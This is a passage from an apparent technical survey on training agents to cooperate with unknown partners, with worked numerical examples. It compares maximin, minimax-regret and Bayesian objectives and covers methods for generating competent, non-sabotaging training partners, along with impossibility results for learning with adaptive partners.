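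Villin and colleagues also use the algorithm where these conditions don't hold. Some of their teams contain several copies of the agent, and a copy that learns at the same time isn't a fixed partner. They replace the other copies with slightly older versions of the agent, which makes the problem approximately single-agent. In their cooking experiments, the policy is a neural network, whose parameters affect many histories at once, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it. In these experiments, they also draw a partner at random 5% of the time to keep their estimates up to date for partners with little or no weight.

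For short tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a method that narrows down the worst-case prior directly. It tries a prior, computes the best response to it, and discards every prior under which that response would have less average regret than under the one tried. A discarded prior can't be the worst case, because the agent could use the same response under it and have less regret.

If L and R are the only partners, we can start with half the weight on each. Left is then the best response, and it has regret only with R, so we discard every prior with less than half its weight on R. Next we try 3/4 on R. Right is now the best response, and it has regret only with L, so we discard every prior with more than 3/4 on R. The midpoint of the remaining range is 5/8, which is the answer. With more partners, each cut has a high probability of removing at least a third of the remaining volume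 of priors. But the method needs an exact or nearly exact best response to every prior it tries, which is rarely available in long tasks.

### Partners near the training set

Real partners will rarely match a training partner exactly. For new partners within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the training set, Villin and colleagues' limit on the fall in the lowest return is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2 r$, with $T$ rounds and a largest reward of $r$ per round. They prove a similar limit for an agent that minimises its largest regret:

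$$\text{rise in largest regret} < \varepsilon T^2 r$$

This is twice as large because a change of partner can affect both the agent's return and the best-response value.

The square of $T$ appears because a different action by the partner can change both the reward in that round and the rest of the game. With $n$ rounds left, the proof allows a loss of up to $\varepsilon r n$ from the partner's behaviour in the current round. Over all rounds, these losses sum to $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T(T+1)r$, which is slightly more than the published limit because the printed proof contains a small error.

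In their three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a new partner's probability of cooperating can differ from a training partner's by up to 25 percentage points in any situation. An agent that always defects earns at least 1 per round, and so at least 3 in total, with any partner. The limit for return is 11.25, which exceeds this guaranteed 3, and the limit for regret is 22.5. The corrected limits are 15 and 30. Total return in this game always lies between 0 and 15, so regret can't exceed 15. The bounds therefore provide no useful guarantee here.

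A more careful calculation helps somewhat. After the same history, a new partner and its nearest training partner can be made to choose the same action with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/2$, by linking their random choices. They then act alike for the first $t$ rounds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$. If rewards lie between 0 and $r$, the agent's returns with the two partners differ by at most

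$$r\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[1-\bigl(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\bigr)^t\Bigr]$$

For the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 6.33, still more than the 3 it is supposed to protect. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) finds similar looseness in the standard bound on how much a policy's value can differ between two similar environments. That bound grows in proportion to the differences between the environments, which is accurate when they are tiny but too pessimistic when they are large.

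The published limit leaves some of the guaranteed 3 only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.13, which is a shift of less than 7 percentage points in the chance of cooperating. The condition is stricter for longer tasks, because the limit grows quadratically with the number of rounds while the largest possible return grows only linearly. Over 1,000 rounds, the limit exceeds the largest possible return unless $\varepsilon$ is below 0.002, which requires a new partner to match a training partner's choices at least 99.9% of the time in every situation.

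## Which partners should count

The policies that maximin and minimax regret select depend on who is in the partner set. Including N is enough to make a maximin agent work Alone. Minimax regret selects the same policy with or without N and S, but a designer who uses it still has to limit the partner set, because some thoroughly uncooperative partners cause a great deal of regret.

Suppose the agent can make one of 100 gestures before it chooses between Left, Right and Alone. Partner G goes left if the agent makes one particular gesture, and otherwise undoes everything, as S does. G's best-response value is 10, because an agent that knows the gesture can make it and go Left. An agent that has to guess almost always earns nothing, so its regret is close to 10.

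If we add 100 partners like G to the original four, one for each gesture, at least one of them will wait for a gesture that the agent makes with probability 0.01 or less. The agent earns at most 0.1 with that partner, so no policy can keep its largest regret below 9.9. The only policy that achieves 9.9 is to pick a gesture at random and always go Left. Without the new partners, the agent would go Right 3/8 of the time. Adding them stops it from ever helping R, and it gains almost nothing in return.

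A signal like G's gesture is called a handshake. Regret can also favour a bad partner when there is no handshake. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses A or B and the partner chooses X or Y. With X, both of the agent's choices earn 5. With Y, A earns 1 and B earns 0. The agent's regret is always zero with X, so a partner that maximises regret will choose Y if the agent ever plays B. The agent then earns at most 1 instead of 5. It still learns to prefer A from this partner, whereas it learns nothing useful from G.

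### How training produced saboteurs

Handshakes became a practical problem when researchers tried to generate varied training partners. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that two partners can act differently at every step and still follow the same convention. For instance, two cooks may take different routes around a kitchen without affecting the people they work with. A better sign of a new convention is that a player who follows it does well with its training partner (self-play) and badly with players who follow other conventions (cross-play). Training for high self-play and low cross-play returns is called adversarial diversity.

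Sarkar and colleagues derive this objective from a measure of coverage. Let $D$ be the set of conventions found so far. Its score is the return that the best-matching member of $D$ earns with a test partner, averaged over test partners. Adding a convention $\sigma$ raises the score by at least

$$p(\sigma)\,\Bigl[\,U(\sigma,\sigma) - \max_{\pi\in D} U(\pi,\sigma)\Bigr]$$

where $p(\sigma)$ is the probability of meeting $\sigma$. The bracket is a kind of regret, since it compares what was possible with $\sigma$ to what the existing conventions can earn. The designer doesn't know $p(\sigma)$, so the training objective leaves it out. A partner like G has a large bracket but may have a tiny $p(\sigma)$, and without $p(\sigma)$ it looks like an excellent addition.

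Sarkar and colleagues describe how such a partner can arise in the cooking game Overcooked. At the start, one player puts a plate in an odd place. The partner it trained with picks up the plate, while any other partner keeps fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the first player ruins the game. The detour barely lowers the trained pair's own returns, but cross-play returns collapse even if the two conventions are otherwise nearly identical.

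Cui and colleagues found the same behaviour that year in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. Sarkar and colleagues report that players in that study deliberately played unplayable cards to end the game. Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, reinterprets what a player has seen so that any history could equally well have come from self-play. This requires hidden information, which Overcooked doesn't have. Charakorn and colleagues' LIPO also minimised cross-play returns but had no effective way to prevent handshakes.

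Sarkar and colleagues propose mixed play as a remedy. Some training games begin with a mixture of self-play and cross-play actions, then switch to pure self-play at a random moment. The players aren't told when this happens, but from then on they are rewarded for doing well. A player that sees an unmoved plate can no longer infer that it should ruin the game, because it may soon be rewarded for cooperating.

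Chaudhary and colleagues object that this only counterbalances the incentive, since the method still rewards low cross-play returns. Wang and colleagues question where the mixed games start, because the opening moves come from a blend of two partner policies and may not lead to the situations the agent will face with this partner.

### Requiring competence

Stone and colleagues' test for comparing agents draws only teams that can reach a minimum score. Wang and colleagues apply a similar condition to each partner. They call a partner competent if its best-response value is at least a threshold $K$. To obtain such partners, they first consider a generator that maximises regret plus a bonus for competence:

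$$\max_{\sigma}\ \bigl[\,R(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda\,U^*(\sigma)\,\bigr]$$

Their Theorem 1 shows how large the weight $\lambda$ must be. Let $U_{\max}$ be the highest best-response value of any partner, and $U_{\min}$ the lowest return that the current agent earns with any partner. A partner that maximises the objective then satisfies

$$U^*(\sigma)\ \ge\ \frac{\lambda\,U_{\max}+U_{\min}}{\lambda+1}$$

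and is therefore competent whenever

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{K-U_{\min}}{U_{\max}-K}$$

If returns run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 8, the weight must be at least $8/2 = 4$. If the threshold is 9, the weight must be at least $9/1 = 9$.

Regret is $U^*(\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma)$, so a partner's score is $(1+\lambda)U^*(\sigma)-U(\pi,\sigma)$. The most competent partner scores at least $\lambda U_{\max}$ because regret is never negative. The generator chooses the highest-scoring partner, so the chosen partner must also score at least $\lambda U_{\max}$. Since $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is at least $U_{\min}$, rearranging then proves the bound.

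A bonus can remove more partners than a threshold would. In the small example, a threshold of 6 requires a weight of $6/4 = 1.5$. L then scores at least 15 from the bonus alone, while R scores at most 15, with up to 6 from regret and 9 from the bonus. With any larger weight, the generator chooses L whatever the agent does, so the agent never practises with R, even though R meets the threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the standard theory for replacing a constraint with a weighted bonus doesn't apply to this objective. In their experiments, the best weights differed between tasks.

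The bonus also doesn't stop the generator from choosing G. G has a best-response value of 10, so it counts as competent at any threshold up to 10 and gets the same bonus as L. Because G causes more regret than L, the generator chooses G over L at every weight.

### Competence in every state reached

G is competent at the start but not after a wrong gesture, when nobody can earn anything with it. Wang and colleagues therefore define sabotage by the states that partner and agent reach together. An objective encourages sabotage if a partner can score higher by lowering the return that any player could earn from those states.

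ROTATE, their full method, collects states from two kinds of game: self-play (SP), where the partner plays with its own best response, and cross-play (XP), where it plays with the agent. Let $R_s$ and $U^*_s$ be the regret and the best-response value counted from state $s$ onwards. The generator then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim XP}\bigl[R_s(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda_1 U^*_s(\sigma)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim SP}\bigl[R_s(\pi,\sigma)+\lambda_2 U^*_s(\sigma)\bigr]$$

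ROTATE estimates the best-response values in cross-play states by having the partner play with the agent up to some point and then replacing the agent with the best response.

Suppose an agent in the gesture example gestures at random and goes Left 5/8 of the time, and the moments before and after the gesture count equally. G causes more regret than L but loses almost half of the cross-play bonus, because $U^*_s$ is nearly always 0 after the gesture. L scores higher than G once $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.875. $\lambda_2$ doesn't matter here, because G is perfectly competent when it plays with its own best response.

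Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to these states. Write $\Lambda=\lambda_1+\lambda_2$. For a partner that maximises the objective, the average of $U^*_s$ over a mixture of cross-play and self-play states is at least

$$\frac{\Lambda\,\bar U_{\max}+2\,\bar U_{\min}}{\Lambda+2}$$

where $\bar U_{\max}$ is the highest average best-response value any partner can achieve over the states it visits, with the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and $\bar U_{\min}$ is the lowest average return any partner gives the agent, with both kinds of state weighted equally. The mixture in the guarantee weights cross-play and self-play states in the ratio $\lambda_1+1$ to $\lambda_2+1$. If both $\lambda$s are 4, $\bar U_{\max}$ is 10 and $\bar U_{\min}$ is 0, the bound is again 8.

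This average doesn't guarantee competence in every state. A partner worth 10 in every self-play state could be worth nothing in 40% of cross-play states and still average 8. Unlike Theorem 1, this theorem also doesn't guarantee a particular return from the start of the game.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea in a small five-round sabotage game. In each round, both players choose H, T or sabotage. They earn 1 if both choose H or both choose T, 0 if one chooses H and the other T, and −1 if either chooses sabotage, which also ends the game. The players see the whole history. Four pairs of choices continue the game, so there are $1+4+16+64+256=341$ histories after which it is still going.

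An agent that starts with T and then copies its partner's last move earns 0 and then 1 four times with a partner who always plays H, so its regret is 1. If that partner instead chooses sabotage after any mismatch, the agent earns −1 in total and its regret is 6. The best-response value is 5 in both cases, since an agent that always plays H never causes a mismatch. A bonus for competence from the start therefore can't discourage this sabotage. A bonus for competence in cross-play states can discourage it, because the best possible return after the mismatch falls from 4 to −1.

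The results fit this account. With plain regret from the start of the game, the final partner chose sabotage almost certainly after more than a third of the 341 histories. ROTATE's final partner almost never chose it after any of them. When Wang and colleagues varied the weights, a start-of-game bonus of weight 5 still left the average sabotage probability at 0.21. In the per-state version, $\lambda_1=3$ alone brought that average to zero, while $\lambda_2=5$ alone left it at 0.08. These averages come from a three-action game in which sabotage is a labelled choice.

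In larger games they had to look for handshakes indirectly. They paired each ROTATE partner with its best response and replaced a growing share of the best response's actions with random ones, expecting a handshake to show up as a sudden collapse in return. In one Overcooked kitchen, the average return fell gradually from 140.6 with no random actions to 102.3 with half of them random. Averaging over many partners could hide collapses at different noise levels, so the return at low noise is better evidence. With 10% random actions it was still 140.4, although a handshake that required one exact action would fail in nearly a tenth of those games. In a foraging game, two of the 30 partners had stopped doing anything, so the competence bonus doesn't always produce competent partners.

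Wang and colleagues consider a robot chef in a corridor kitchen that is only one person wide. The robot cooks well, but stops for the rest of the session if anyone comes too close. The best response to the robot is to keep away from it, so the robot is competent from the start, but once it has stopped, nobody can finish a dish. A manufacturer might have added the stop for safety, or an adversarial objective might have produced it because stopping increases the agent's regret. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so Wang and colleagues treat sabotage as a property of the training objective rather than the partner.

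Even with the robot classified, we still have to decide whether to train with it. An objective that rewards competence in every state makes the generator less likely to produce robots that stop, whatever their reason for stopping. But a real kitchen might have such a robot, and an agent that never met one in training would have had no reason to learn to keep its distance.

### Requiring a partner to be rational for someone

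Lauffer and colleagues use no threshold and count a partner only if its policy is a best response to at least one policy the other player could follow. In a zero-sum game, this condition doesn't change the worst case, because an adversary that minimises the victim's return is already playing its best response to the victim. In a cooperative game, it rules out an adversary whose actions are bad for both players whatever the other player does.

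In the matrix game, the adversary can no longer choose E. If the victim plays A, the adversary instead chooses D, the best response to B. The victim still does badly, but can now do better by playing B more often. At equilibrium, the victim plays A and B equally often.

The condition is hard to impose directly because it requires that a suitable policy exist somewhere among all possible ones. Lauffer and colleagues therefore give the adversary its own training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to maximize its reward with the manipulator, which keeps it close to a best response to at least one partner. The manipulator learns to play in a way that makes the adversary a difficult partner for the victim.

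In each update, the method copies the adversary and trains the copy for a few steps with the manipulator. It then pairs the copy with the victim and measures the victim's return. It computes how a small change in the manipulator would have altered the copy's training, and changes the manipulator in the direction that lowers the victim's return. The real adversary then takes one ordinary learning step with the manipulator. After training, the designer discards the manipulator.

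The adversary also practises a little with the victim. Otherwise, the manipulator could succeed by keeping the adversary in situations unlike those it meets with the victim, so that the adversary plays badly with the victim out of inexperience. Lauffer and colleagues apply the same construction to adversarial diversity and to PAIRED, with a partner in place of the maze.

In the small example, this condition removes S (undoing everything). If the agent works Alone, L (going left), R (going right) and N (staying away) all earn more than S, and whatever else the agent does, at least one of them still earns more. The condition keeps N because N is a best response to an agent that always works Alone. But N only ties with L and R, which also earn 3 with that agent, so N would no longer qualify if turning up were worth even 0.01 more than staying away.

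G also qualifies, because it is a best response to an agent that always makes the right gesture and goes Left. What G would do after another gesture never affects their return. Wang and colleagues point out that a partner can be a best response to someone and still sabotage states which that person never reaches. Requiring the partner to be a best response to someone who makes every gesture with some probability prevents this, because undoing everything would then lower their return. Policies in training are usually somewhat random, which may be why Lauffer and colleagues' method avoided sabotage in their experiments.

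The condition also excludes some useful partners. A clumsy partner might go Left on 80% of days and accidentally undo everything on the other 20%. An agent that goes Left earns 8 on average with this partner, so the partner passes a competence threshold of 6. But its accidents are never a best response to anyone, so it fails the rationality condition. Most people make mistakes of this kind, so a designer who requires strict rationality would exclude them.

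### Searching inside a model of cooperative partners

Chaudhary and colleagues' method, GOAT, considers only partners that a frozen generative model can produce. The model learned from recorded games among simulated cooperative partners. A separate network, the adversary, transforms a random vector into another vector, from which the model produces a partner. That partner plays once with a copy of itself and once with the agent, and the difference between the two returns is the estimated regret. The adversary learns to increase this difference, while the agent learns to reduce it.

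Chaudhary and colleagues argue that the model can't simulate sabotage or handshakes, because it has learned only from cooperative play and the adversary can't alter it. This is plausible for vectors like those the model produced from its training games. It is less certain for other vectors, which the adversary may choose if they produce more regret. The argument also depends on the recordings, since a model trained on partners who used handshakes would learn to imitate them.

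Measuring regret against how well a partner plays with a copy of itself excludes some partners in a different way. In the game where two players must take different objects, a partner who always takes object 1 fails with its copy, so its estimated regret is zero or negative. This holds even when the agent also always takes object 1 and the true regret is 1. GOAT's adversary is therefore not rewarded for choosing this partner. The estimate works best in tasks where two players who act the same way can do well together.

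### One partner for each response the agent needs

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023), in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, choose training partners based on the best responses the agent needs to learn. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any of its policies would leave some partner without a best response. The designer then needs only one training partner for each policy in the set.

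In the small example without gestures, the minimum coverage set is Left, Right and Alone. Partners L, R and N are enough to teach these responses, and S adds nothing because every policy is a best response to it. Splitting N into two types changed the agent's choice under equal weights, but it doesn't require another training partner here because Alone is the best response to both types.

Computing the set exactly is infeasible in most tasks, so Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, looks for pairs of an agent policy $\pi_i$ and a partner $\sigma_i$. It maximises the total return of the pairs, subject to two conditions for every $i \neq j$:

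$$U(\pi_j,\sigma_i)+\tau\le U(\pi_i,\sigma_i),\qquad U(\pi_i,\sigma_j)+\tau\le U(\pi_i,\sigma_i)$$

Here $\tau$ is a small positive number. The conditions require $\pi_i$ to do better with $\sigma_i$ than any other policy on the list does, and better with $\sigma_i$ than with any other partner on the list. The algorithm adjusts the weight of each condition during training, whereas adversarial diversity gives all cross-play returns the same fixed weight.

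One of the tasks used to test L-BRDiv shows why a fixed weight on cross-play returns can fail. Two players each go to a corner of a grid. They earn 10 if they meet at A or at B, 8 if they meet at C or at D, and 6 if one is at A or B and the other is at C or D. They earn nothing if one is at A and the other at B, or if one is at C and the other at D. Suppose the designer wants four partners and maximises total self-play returns minus $\alpha$ times total cross-play returns. One partner for each corner scores $36-48\alpha$. Two partners for A and two for B score $40-40\alpha$, which is higher for every $\alpha \ge 0$. The designer therefore chooses duplicate partners, and the agent never practises meeting at C or D. L-BRDiv found all four conventions.

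Minimum coverage does not exclude handshakes. Suppose there are 100 gestures. For each one, one possible partner goes left only after that gesture, another goes right only after it, and a third stays away after it and otherwise undoes everything. The minimum coverage set then grows from three policies to 300.

Rahman and colleagues say that designers should not rule out self-sabotaging partners, because real teammates may behave that way. In their experiments, however, they prevented such partners from arising by hiding information about the teammate, and they leave the task of discouraging self-sabotage to future work. ROTATE, which all three also co-wrote, assumes that teammates act in good faith, so the agent won't meet such partners.

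### The restrictions in the small example

L and R count under all the conditions that give a definite answer. The conditions differ on N, S and G:

| Condition | N | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent from the start, $K$ above 3 and up to 6 | out | out | in |
| Competent in every state, same $K$ | out | out | out |
| Best response to someone | in | out | in |
| Needed for a minimum coverage set | in | out | in |

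GOAT isn't in the table because its answer depends on the recorded games.

A threshold affects maximin much more than minimax regret. Without gestures, the two objectives select the following policies:

| Threshold $K$ | Partners kept | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L, R, N, S | every policy ties | Left 5/8, Right 3/8 |
| above 0, up to 3 | L, R, N | Alone | Left 5/8, Right 3/8 |
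| above 3, up to 6 | L, R | Left 3/8, Right 5/8 | Left 5/8, Right 3/8 |
| above 6, up to 10 | L | Left | Left |

When only L and R count, maximin guarantees a return of 3.75 and no longer makes the agent give up on cooperation. But its regret with L is 6.25, while the minimax-regret mix has a regret of 3.75 with either partner. Minimax regret has a higher average return than maximin if L makes up more than 3/8 of the partners, and a lower one if L makes up less.

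Raising the threshold also brings maximin and minimax regret closer together. If every partner's best-response value lies between the threshold $K$ and the maximum $U_{\max}$, the maximin policy's largest regret exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most $U_{\max}-K$. With a threshold of 8 and a maximum of 10, choosing maximin instead of minimax regret adds at most 2 to the largest regret. Wang and colleagues make the related point that once a partner is known to be competent, a low return with the agent is a good sign in training, because it indicates a convention the agent hasn't learned.

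### Whether a restriction is a prior in disguise

A Bayesian can object that all these conditions bring back the prior the designer was trying to avoid. Excluding a partner amounts to giving it a probability of zero, and a designer who knows too little to assign probabilities shouldn't be that confident. Sarkar and colleagues' formula shows the same difficulty, because the value of adding a partner depends on the chance of meeting that partner.

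In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) accept that training methods differ in what they assume about future partners, and they explicitly assume that a partner is equally likely to follow any convention. They group the training partners by how well each does with the others, then choose a group at random and a partner from that group, so common conventions aren't sampled more often than rare ones. This is a prior over conventions instead of policies, and the prior depends on how finely the designer divides the partners into groups.

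The objection is stronger when the agent could have earned more with the excluded partner. Excluding S requires no judgement about how common it is, because no policy earns anything with it. Excluding the 100 partners like G is nearly as harmless, because no policy can earn more than 0.1 on average across them.

With N, the exclusion is a judgement about frequency. An agent that always works Alone earns 3 with L, R and N. The maximin policy for L and R alone earns 3.75 with those two and nothing with N. If $n$ is the share of partners who are like N, leaving N out raises the average return when

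$$3.75\,(1-n) > 3$$

which means that $n$ must be below 20%. A designer who excludes N and then uses maximin is acting as if fewer than one partner in five stays at home. The same applies to the robot with the safety stop. An agent that knows to keep its distance can work with it perfectly well, so excluding it is reasonable only if such robots are rare.

The designer can reply that this is still much less than a full prior. It is easier to be sure that fewer than 20% of partners will stay at home than to say whether the figure is 2% or 10%, and the designer doesn't have to say how often L and R appear. Competence may also be part of the task, as in Stone and colleagues' test. Where it isn't, the designer can vary the threshold and see whether the chosen policy changes. In the small example, minimax regret gives the same policy for every threshold up to 6, so a designer who uses it doesn't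 need to decide whether N counts.

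## When partners react to the agent

A partner that remembers the agent's moves may react to them. The definition of regret used so far allows for this, because the best-response value $U^*(\sigma)$ is what the agent could have earned by following another policy from the first move, with the partner reacting to that policy. Much research on learning in repeated games uses a different regret, which compares what the agent earned with what it could have earned if the partner had made the same moves regardless. The two can differ completely when the partner's moves depend on the agent's.

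### Two kinds of regret

Researchers call the version with fixed moves external regret. Suppose the agent and the partner choose actions $a_t$ and $b_t$ in round $t$, and $r(a,b)$ is the agent's reward. Over $T$ rounds, the external regret is

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\,r(a,b_t)-r(a_t,b_t)\,\bigr]$$

External regret is the most the agent could have gained by repeating a single action instead, if the partner's moves had stayed the same. Some learning algorithms guarantee that the average regret per round falls to zero or below, whatever the partner does.

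In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham use the Prisoner's Dilemma to show what is wrong with this guarantee. In their version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The partner plays tit-for-tat. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always cooperates earns 300, but its external regret is 100, because defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 400. An agent that always defects earns only 103, because the partner defects from the second round on. It still has no external regret, because defecting is the best reply to every move the partner made.

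Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use adaptive regret instead:

$$\max_{e\in E}\ V(e,\sigma)-V(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $V$ is the long-run average return per round, and $E$ is a list of alternative policies, called experts. The partner reacts to whichever policy the agent follows. This is the regret defined at the start, except that returns are averaged and the alternatives are limited to those in $E$.

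### The example over many rounds

Suppose L, R, N and S behave the same way in each of $T$ rounds, and after each round the agent sees what its partner did. One round is enough to identify the partner, so the agent can best-respond from the second round on. All its regret then comes from the first round, where the original table of regrets applies. The mix of 5/8 Left and 3/8 Right is still the best opening, and the largest total regret is 3.75 however many rounds are played. Over 100 rounds, that is less than 0.04 per round.

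Total regret stays bounded even if the agent sees only its own return. The agent can go Left, switch to Right if Left earns nothing, and then work Alone if Right also earns nothing. The total is 0 with L and S, and 6 with R and N.

Now suppose L and R can quit. L goes left in the first round and continues only if the agent went Left too. Otherwise L leaves for good and takes the tools, so the agent can earn nothing afterwards, even by working Alone. R does the same on the right. The agent still learns who its partner is after one round, but the partner may already have quit. Opening with Right loses 10 in every round with L, and opening with Left loses 6 in every round with R. Both regrets are $T$ times their single-round values, so it is still best to open with Left with probability 5/8 and Right with probability 3/8, but the largest regret is now $3.75T$. Opening with Alone doesn't help,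 because L and R both quit then too.

If a partner who quits leaves the tools behind, the agent can go on earning 3 per round by itself. The smallest possible largest regret is then

$$\frac{(7T+3)(3T+3)}{10T+6}$$

which is about 2.1 per round in a long game. The totals compare as follows:

| Rounds | Fixed partners | L and R may quit, nothing left to earn | L and R may quit, Alone still pays 3 |
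|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 37.5 | 22.7 |
| 100 | 3.75 | 375 | 211.7 |

External regret leaves out nearly all of this loss. If the agent opens with Right and L leaves with the tools, the record shows L going left once and then being absent. Against those recorded moves, always going Left would have earned 10 in the first round and nothing later, so the external regret totals 10, although the agent has lost 10 in every round. The robot chef that stops for the rest of the session when someone comes too close would cause the same kind of loss.

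The quitting partners also change what the other two objectives recommend. With S left out, maximin selects Alone in a single round because of N. Over ten rounds, if L and R take the tools when they quit, opening with Alone guarantees only 3, while opening with a joint job loses only 3 with N, who doesn't react. The maximin policy now opens with Left 27% of the time, Right 45% and Alone 28%, and then best-responds, which secures 27.84 with each of the three partners. As the game gets longer, the chance of opening with Alone falls towards 20%. A worst-case designer has to try to cooperate here because the partners who won't wait for the agent are now among the worst cases.

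For a Bayesian designer, a longer game also makes Alone a worse opening. But the choice between Left and Right depends on whether $10\beta(L)$ exceeds $6\beta(R)$, whatever the length of the game. The same holds with fixed partners, but a wrong opening with them loses at most 10 in total, because the agent can best-respond from the second round on. When partners react to the agent, the loss from a wrong opening grows in proportion to $T$.

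### No algorithm can learn to cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek study a game that two players repeat forever. The agent knows the rewards but not the partner's policy. They begin with a case much like the one above. The agent has two actions and the partner has three, and the agent earns:

| Partner's action | if the agent plays $a_1$ | if the agent plays $a_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1$ | 2 | 0 |
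| $b_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $b_3$ | 1 | 1 |

One possible partner plays $b_1$ until the agent plays $a_2$, and another plays $b_2$ until the agent plays $a_1$. Each then plays $b_3$ forever. Game theorists call such policies grim triggers. The agent's first move determines which partner it averages 2 with, and it averages 1 with the other. The best it can do is toss a coin once and stick with the result, which averages 1.5 with each and leaves an adaptive regret of 0.5. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that grim triggers may seem unrealistic between teammates, but think a partner could well fall back on something safe if the agent's early moves were unexpected.

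One response is to consider only "flexible" partners, which roughly means that a trial of some fixed length is enough to judge any expert, whatever happened before. Earlier algorithms can guarantee zero adaptive regret with such partners, but this condition excludes some ordinary learners. In fictitious play, a classic learning rule, a player best-responds to how often the other player has chosen each action. If the agent has played $a_1$ 1,000 times, a partner who uses this rule keeps playing $b_1$ until the agent has played $a_2$ more than 1,000 times. The agent's payoff is 0 during this trial, although $a_2$ would eventually yield 2. A fair trial takes longer the longer the game has lasted, so no fixed length is always enough.

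Loftin and Oliehoek therefore weaken the condition. A partner is "open-ended" if, for each expert, following that expert forever gives the same long-run average payoff regardless of the history so far. With such a partner, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake, but recovery can take arbitrarily long. Fictitious play is open-ended with respect to fixed actions in every fully cooperative game with finitely many actions.

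Even this isn't enough. Suppose each player picks one of $n \ge 3$ actions, and they earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The experts are the $n$ fixed actions. For every learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with whom its adaptive regret is at least

$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{n-2}{n}-\delta\right]^2$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With ten actions this is about 0.32 per round, and with more actions it approaches 0.5.

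To prove this, Loftin and Oliehoek design the partner around the algorithm. If the algorithm always settles on one action eventually, the partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. After that, the partner copies the agent's previous action if it was the one the agent was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps playing at random. The agent has probably settled on a different action, so it earns $1/n$ per round when it could have earned 1.

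An algorithm that never stops switching actions instead fails because it almost always leaves each one too soon. Whenever the agent turns to a new action, the partner predicts how long the agent will stay with it, plays at random for that long, and would match it only afterwards. If the agent had kept to any one of the actions, it would have earned 1 in the long run. The partner makes each prediction less likely to be wrong than the last, which keeps the total probability of ever predicting wrongly below $\delta$.

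An algorithm can also randomize whether it settles. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that it keeps switching when its partner plays at random, and let $x=(n-2)/n-\delta$. The two constructions give regrets of at least $x-\gamma$ and $\gamma x$. The larger bound is smallest when $\gamma=x/(1+x)$, where both equal $x^2/(1+x)$. This is at least the earlier bound of $x^2/2$.

The result is limited because the partner has to know the algorithm, and a different algorithm might do well with the same partner. If it is random whether the algorithm settles, there may be no computer program that can predict it. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. The partners in the proof are strange teammates, because they play at random just long enough for the agent to give up. By contrast, an agent in the matching game can cooperate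 with a fictitious player by choosing an action and repeating it.

The theorem means that a designer who uses regret cannot guarantee that average regret will vanish with every forgiving partner. The designer can still look for the policy that minimizes the maximum regret, but partners like these may determine which policy that is. They also make sabotage a bigger problem in training, since a partner who never forgives can cause regret in every remaining round.

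The theorem doesn't affect maximin's guarantee, because that guarantee involves no comparison with a best response. In the matching game, an agent that plays at random earns $1/n$ per round with any partner. This is poor if the partner would have matched any action the agent kept playing.

A Bayesian agent will also do badly with some open-ended partner, but its designer never promised good results with every partner and can give such partners little weight in the prior. The harder problem is writing a prior over partners who learn. Type-based updating requires the prior to give positive weight to the partner's true policy. As Loftin and Oliehoek point out, that policy may depend on what the partner believes about the agent, whose own policy depends on the prior. In that case, the designer would need to know the agent's policy before writing the prior that shapes it.

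### Partners who adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting why partners adapt instead of how quickly they forgive. Their first proposal, computational rationality, requires the partner to play a best response to its beliefs about the agent and, if several policies are equally good, to use the simplest. If the partner in the matrix game is sure the agent will play $a_1$, always playing $b_1$ earns as much as the grim trigger and is simpler, so the grim trigger isn't rational. If the partner thinks the agent is equally likely to always play $a_1$ or always play $a_2$, a policy that adapts to the agent is worth the extra complexity.

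This is stricter than Lauffer and colleagues' condition. The version of L that quits meets their condition, because an agent that always goes Left never makes it quit. Under computational rationality, a partner who expects that agent would go Left every time.

The second proposal limits how many steps of reasoning a partner uses. Players at the lowest level ignore what the other player does, those at the next level adapt to such players, and those above adapt to players who adapt. This would allow partners that learn in complicated ways but might exclude partners whose behaviour would not make sense with any plausible agent. Loftin and Oliehoek offer no algorithm with a guarantee under either proposal. People also quit out of frustration or caution, and an agent designed for rational partners may be unprepared for that.

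### Limiting the promise

Limiting the partner's memory is another way to get a guarantee. Arora, Dekel and Tewari study agents that see only the reward of the action they took in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012), and use "policy regret" for a closely related measure over finitely many rounds. They show that no algorithm can make average policy regret vanish against every adversary with unlimited memory. If the memory is bounded, they can convert any algorithm whose average ordinary regret vanishes into one whose average policy regret vanishes.

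Powers and Shoham combine several promises. They ask an algorithm to meet three criteria, each to within a small error and with high probability, after a limited number of rounds:

- **Targeted optimality:** with any partner in a chosen target class, it earns nearly as much as a best response.
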